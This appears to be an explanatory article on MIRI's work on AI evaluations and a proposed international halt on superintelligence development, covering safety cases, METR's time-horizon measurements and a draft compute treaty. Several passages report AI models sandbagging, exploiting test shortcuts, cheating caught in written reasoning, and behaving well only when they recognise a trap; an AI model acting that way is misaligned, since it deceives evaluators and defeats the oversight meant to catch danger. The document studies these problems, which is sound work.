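The example shows that a low score can be badly wrong. It doesn't show that every low score is untrustworthy, since forbidding a model to reason is an obvious fault in a test, and two researchers fixed it within months. A high score can also be unreliable, even as a lower bound on what a model can do. On a second group of tests, models could earn points through an unintended shortcut, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55% when Glazunov and Brand removed it.

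A model's failure on a test is also some evidence, and its strength depends on how often the test would detect a capable model. Suppose evaluators think a model is as likely as not to be capable of something dangerous, and their test would detect a capable model nine times in ten. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable falls from 50% to about 9%. If the test would detect a capable model only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47%. In these terms, Barnett and Thiergart claim that evaluators can't tell which kind of test they have.

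That claim seems too strong for misuse, where evaluators can compare their efforts with what real attackers manage, but it is much more convincing for misalignment. Evaluators can train a sandbagging model to show a skill that humans can demonstrate, but they have no examples to train it on for an attack that no human has invented. They can set traps in which a model seems able to do harm unnoticed, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the trap. They also have no way to measure what goals a model acquired in training, which was the subject of Barnett's earlier report with Gillen. Testing a model after training may also be too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm during training or internal use.

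Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental "within the current paradigm", by which they mean judging a model from its observed behaviour. A method for reading a model's goals from its internals might therefore avoid these limits.

### The case for relying on tests

Other researchers had already written down many of the same assumptions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues listed the premises of an "inability argument", which holds that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm, in *Safety Cases* (March 2024). One premise is that the testers are about as good as both the users and the AI at finding ways to do harm. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments. Barnett and Thiergart's main additions were their verdicts on the assumptions and the rule that development should stop without a justification.

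Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, make the best argument for evaluations in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their template is for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They start with the easiest threats instead of trying to test every conceivable one. For example, they test whether the model lets someone without security training find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model can't help with that, it is unlikely to help with anything harder.

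The developer then must show, through expert opinion or trials with people, that its hacking exercises are a good stand-in for real attacks. The template lists every assumption as a separate claim that needs support, and does the same for "defeaters", the reasons the argument might fail. To catch new kinds of attack that nobody can test for, the developer monitors the model after release and revises the safety case if needed. Goemans and colleagues admit that none of this guarantees safety. But developers already rely on unstated arguments of this kind, and stating them lets critics see exactly where they disagree.

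This answers much of what Barnett and Thiergart say about misuse, and it already makes its assumptions explicit, as they ask. But starting with the easiest threat assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for the model. That is reasonable when the model is helping an amateur, but an AI acting alone might fail an apprentice's exercise and still manage something no apprentice could. Monitoring after release helps only if people survive the first attack of a new kind and can still withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues leave loss of control to a separate safety case, so they don't claim to have solved the problem that worries Barnett and Thiergart most.

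### Would the rule amount to a halt?

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, but anyone acting on it still needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues for expressing that confidence as a probability. Doing so shows how demanding Barnett and Thiergart's rule is. If the seven assumptions behind a forecast are independent and each is 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^7, or about 70%. To be 99% sure of all seven, a developer would have to be about 99.86% sure of each. In practice the assumptions will often hold or fail together, which makes the standard somewhat easier to meet. But Barnett and Thiergart think developers of autonomous systems can't justify some of the assumptions at all.

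They present the rule as a practical measure to improve transparency, but by their own reasoning it would stop work on any high-risk system whose developer relies on evaluations to rule out harm from the AI itself. It still differs from the international Halt that MIRI wants, because a single country could adopt it and a developer could continue work by making a different argument for safety. Goemans and colleagues mention two such arguments: that safeguards would contain the model, and that the model reliably behaves well even when it could do harm.

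Barnett and Thiergart admit they have no adequate replacement for evaluations. They recommend outside audits with the same access to models that developers have, red lines set well short of real danger, stronger security, monitoring for misalignment, and more research. Until someone finds a better argument for safety, their rule amounts to a halt for the systems it covers. The halt doesn't make the rule wrong, since other dangerous industries, including nuclear power and aviation, also use safety cases. Anyone who accepts their conclusions about autonomous systems and still wants development to continue has to say which assumptions they would take on trust.

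### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators have since made progress on sandbagging and elicitation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. An AI reviewer examined the model's written reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. The completed checklist resembles the declaration Barnett and Thiergart wanted. Reading a model's reasoning, however, helps only while the model writes down what it is actually doing. METR said the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

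Meanwhile, models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a set, its score reveals little about what it can't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Results also became more sensitive to how the data were analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

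Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost over a million dollars.

Forecasting is still difficult even for specialists. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. In November ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. Estimates of individual horizons were less certain and could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Evaluators can therefore measure the general trend on software tasks fairly well, but they can't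 predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous capability, which developers need to know before training it.

Some abilities are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, worries that benchmarks overstate what models can do, the opposite of Barnett and Thiergart's worry. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and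 Google's data on real work, at an 80% success rate, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If he is right, success on a benchmark is a poor lower bound on what a model can do at work. But weak results at work don't set an upper bound either, for the same reason that weak test results don't.

A precursor threshold is of limited use as a warning if experts with unusual access still can't settle, months later, whether a model crossed it, as happened with Anthropic's models in 2026. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research, which Barnett and Thiergart had said could leave human evaluators struggling to keep up. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already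 crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

It is unclear whether any law or company policy now requires developers to publish and justify their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart proposed. Outside experts do review some companies' arguments for safety, but on terms that limit what the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),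 Anthropic gave METR much more internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

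## From commenting on rules to designing an international halt

In 2024 the Technical Governance Team mostly commented on other people's proposals. In 2025 it began to write its own, about the international halt that MIRI had made its first policy aim in January 2024. Barnett worked on four of the main papers. He was first author of a research agenda, with one co-author, and of a paper on what a halt would require, with two. He was also the sole author of a study of algorithmic progress and one of four equal authors of a draft treaty. Thiergart, who no longer leads the team, isn't an author of any of them.

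### Four scenarios and an Off Switch

The agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), came out in May 2025. Barnett and his colleague Aaron Scher listed about 400 research questions and sorted most of them into four scenarios for how governments might respond as companies approach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially outperforms human experts at all cognitive work. They rated each scenario for the risk of losing control of AI, misuse, war, and lock-in (a lasting bad order, such as a stable world dictatorship).

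In the Light-Touch scenario, governments leave companies mostly alone, as they did in 2025. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control and of misuse as high, partly because they expect developers to openly release models that could help someone build a biological weapon. In a US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. They take this idea from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such a project could keep the technology from terrorists, but they rate every other risk as high. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, rival states hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The main danger is war. The arrangement also needs an awkward level of security, good enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies and saboteurs.

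Barnett and Scher prefer a scenario in which governments build an Off Switch and eventually use it to start a Halt. They rate its risk of lock-in as medium and its other risks as low. They admit that a Halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody would still have to learn how to build ASI safely, which could take decades.

They argue for the Off Switch separately from the Halt. People who expect alignment to be easy may still want governments to be able to stop AI development, and the same powers would help against terrorism. This makes the Off Switch easier to support than a Halt. But anyone who worries about what governments would do with the power to shut down computing has a reason to oppose the Off Switch even if nobody ever uses it.

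If a Halt held, it would provide the defence against careless competitors that Barnett and Gillen had lacked in January 2024. The low rating for war also seems to depend on the Halt holding, because the draft treaty that the team published six months later allows military strikes on data centres.

### What a halt would require

In July, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 measures in six groups:

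- locating AI chips, for example by tracking shipments or inspecting data centres;
- controlling the factories that make the chips;
- monitoring or limiting what the chips do;
- watching developers by other means, such as auditors, whistleblowers and spies;
- keeping model weights and algorithmic secrets from spreading;
- restricting research into better algorithms.

Some of these need no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, for instance, but chips that securely report their location have no working prototypes. Barnett and colleagues then compared five plans, the first two their own.

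| Plan | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | An emergency response, then worldwide monitoring of chips, strict limits on training, a ban on algorithmic research, and tight security for models |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Stopping production of new AI chips; controls on existing chips and on research would help but may not be necessary |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences based on training compute, bans on dangerous abilities such as self-improvement, and a treaty against ASI for two decades |
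| *Keep the Future Human* | Limits on training compute that the chips' own hardware enforces, and stricter legal liability |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threats of sabotage, export controls, and security for model weights and algorithms |

All five require substantial control over AI chips. The moratorium is the easiest to check, because rivals can see for themselves whether a large factory is running. But it works only if governments impose it before developers have enough chips to build dangerous AI. Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

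### How much compute new algorithms need

Researchers need chips for their experiments, so controlling chips might also slow the search for better algorithms, which would make the controls more useful. Barnett tested this in a solo paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the computing operations in its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

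Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, typically because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation. Among the rest, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

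Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A single H100 running at half its maximum speed could repeat them in about a day.

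Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need support from other measures, such as laws. Caps might have more effect later, because if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings are compatible, because Barnett's method counts minor and major improvements equally. A cap that blocks half the innovations might therefore block much more than half the progress, but Barnett left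 measuring this for future work.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the team published a treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Barnett is one of its four authors, but it isn't known which parts he wrote. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day.

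The main limits apply to training compute:

- The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, except for activities the technical body considers safe, which might include medical technology or self-driving cars.
- Developers need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.
- For models that existed before the treaty, the ban on further training starts at 10^23.

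DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover new models of a size several companies had already trained. People could keep using the existing ones. Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for what models can do, as the team did in 2024.

Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. They would also ban or monitor research into better general-purpose training methods, faster AI chips, and ways to spread training across multiple sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

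Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^22 operations on 64 H100s. The chips are already in a declared data centre, though the company may own them. Before starting, the company submits its code, its data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both have to agree in writing. At the efficiency the draft assumes, the run takes about nine days. The technical body can demand copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model to see whether the thresholds need to change.

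If the company has invented a better training method, the inspectors refuse the run and have evidence of illegal research. If the company wants to use 2 × 10^24 operations, it needs an exemption. Spending 2 × 10^23 operations improving a model from before the treaty is also illegal.

The company could cheat by using 16 H100s in an ordinary office, which the treaty leaves unmonitored. It would finish the original run in about five weeks, quite possibly unnoticed. Reaching 10^24 operations on those chips would take two years. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models trained with about 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless.

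Countries would respond to serious violations, including those by non-members, with sanctions at first. They could go on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that leaves the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

### Secret projects and countries that refuse to join

Scher addressed the fear of secret projects in a post for MIRI that November. He guessed that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. At the draft's assumed efficiency, even 10,000 H100s would reach the banned level in about 28 hours and 10^26 operations in about four months.

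However, a cheat would have to use those chips without anyone finding them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Scher added that hidden chips wear out, that whistleblowers may come forward, and that the threat of force would deter governments. The hardest case for the treaty seems to be a secret project spread over many small sites, which the team has since studied.

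One reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying unwanted chips and hiring unemployed researchers. Scher replied that chips would keep their value, because people could still legally run existing models on them, and that governments would police smuggling and recruitment much as they do for weapons of mass destruction. He conceded that the problem was "non-trivial".

MIRI's plan for countries that refuse to join relies on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors. Members would deny chips to outsiders and offer access to any country that joined. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite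 sanctions, and MIRI says a single ASI anywhere would be enough for disaster. MIRI also admits that a pause can't eliminate the risk without global coverage.

### How better algorithms erode the thresholds

In drafting the treaty, the team assumed that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, the same trend it had cited to BIS in 2024. A month later the team published a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly developers learned to match an existing level of capability with less training compute. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold fall each year, and the median was 16-fold. The author's overall forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

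If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop below the treaty's ban threshold in a little over four years. If the requirement falls twentyfold a year, that will take about a year and a half, and after three years developers will be able to train the same ability with 10^22 operations, which require no approval.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because developers may tune newer models to do well on the benchmarks that measure capability. In a discussion of the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind appears to have agreed that threefold was too low; he and the post's author disagreed more about the method. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing the assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests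 that most of the gain may come from better data, in which case inspectors would need to police data sets as closely as code.

The treaty mainly addresses this fall by banning the research that causes it. Scher guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would continue at about a third of its current rate. If the current rate is twentyfold a year, the compute needed for the dangerous ability would still fall below the ban's threshold in about four and a half years. The technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, and for longer with the council's approval. But inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to suppress research much more thoroughly than in Scher's scenario.

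### The cost of policing research

Scher took up this problem alone in June 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower rewards, international search warrants, monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. He says some may prove undesirable. He calls clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and cites Barnett's finding that clusters of that size were enough for about half the innovations. He relies partly on deterrence, and guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level.

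There are perhaps only tens of thousands of relevant researchers, which limits how many people governments would need to watch. But Scher also expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. Governments can monitor these systems without violating anyone's privacy, but people can copy and hide them far more easily than they can hide a research team.

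Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first ASI, and that this would threaten freedom more. This is a good answer if ASI is close and somebody can control it. If ASI is far off, the treaty imposes surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may not happen for decades.

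### Political will and rival plans

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist. They propose starting with a joint US-Chinese declaration and limited sharing of information, and adding binding limits only later. Scher argues that leaders who believed ASI would probably kill everyone would accept invasive inspections and spend billions to make them work. That may be true, but the treaty can't create that belief. A leader who feared ASI and also distrusted China might prefer to sabotage Chinese projects, as in one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios.

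*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that international proposals of this kind depend on mechanisms that aren't yet good enough for governments to use, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that Scher co-wrote, is more hopeful. It says governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. As a cruder fallback, the draft treaty would keep inspectors in the data centres, and operators would have to turn off any chips if the inspectors couldn't tell what they were doing. This makes a halt more workable, but people could lose AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

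Some people would rather not halt at all. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed investing heavily in defensive technology. Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, since some weapons, especially biological ones, seem easier to build than to defend against. Anthropic hopes to use AI to automate alignment research, which might mean that a short pause is enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They grant that the plan might work, so their case for a long halt depends on how much risk of failure people will accept. Eva B shares MIRI's goal but proposes that middle powers begin a treaty without waiting for the United States and China.

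### The team's work in late 2026

Much of the team's work in 2026 dealt with weak points in the treaty. MIRI says the team published on covert distributed training in April and on information leaks from data centres in May. A July project studied whether slower connections between chips could prevent training while letting people use existing models. In August, one of the team's fellows examined what happens to training thresholds as models do more of their computation while answering. MIRI's index lists these posts without authors, so Barnett's contribution to them is unclear.

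Barnett helped set up MIRI's fellowship. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) described an eight-week programme, planned for early 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. MIRI says it ran the fellowship in summer 2026, partly to expand the team, and doesn't plan another soon. Barnett's known work from 2025 is about halting AI development, but there is little public information about what he is working on now.

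It is also unclear whether any government has taken up the proposals. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed international plans for controlling compute at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The wider debate has moved somewhat closer to MIRI's concerns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a November paper on verifying AI restraint, cites Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sixteen months earlier, Barnett and Scher had based their scenario of a US race to advanced AI partly on his writing.
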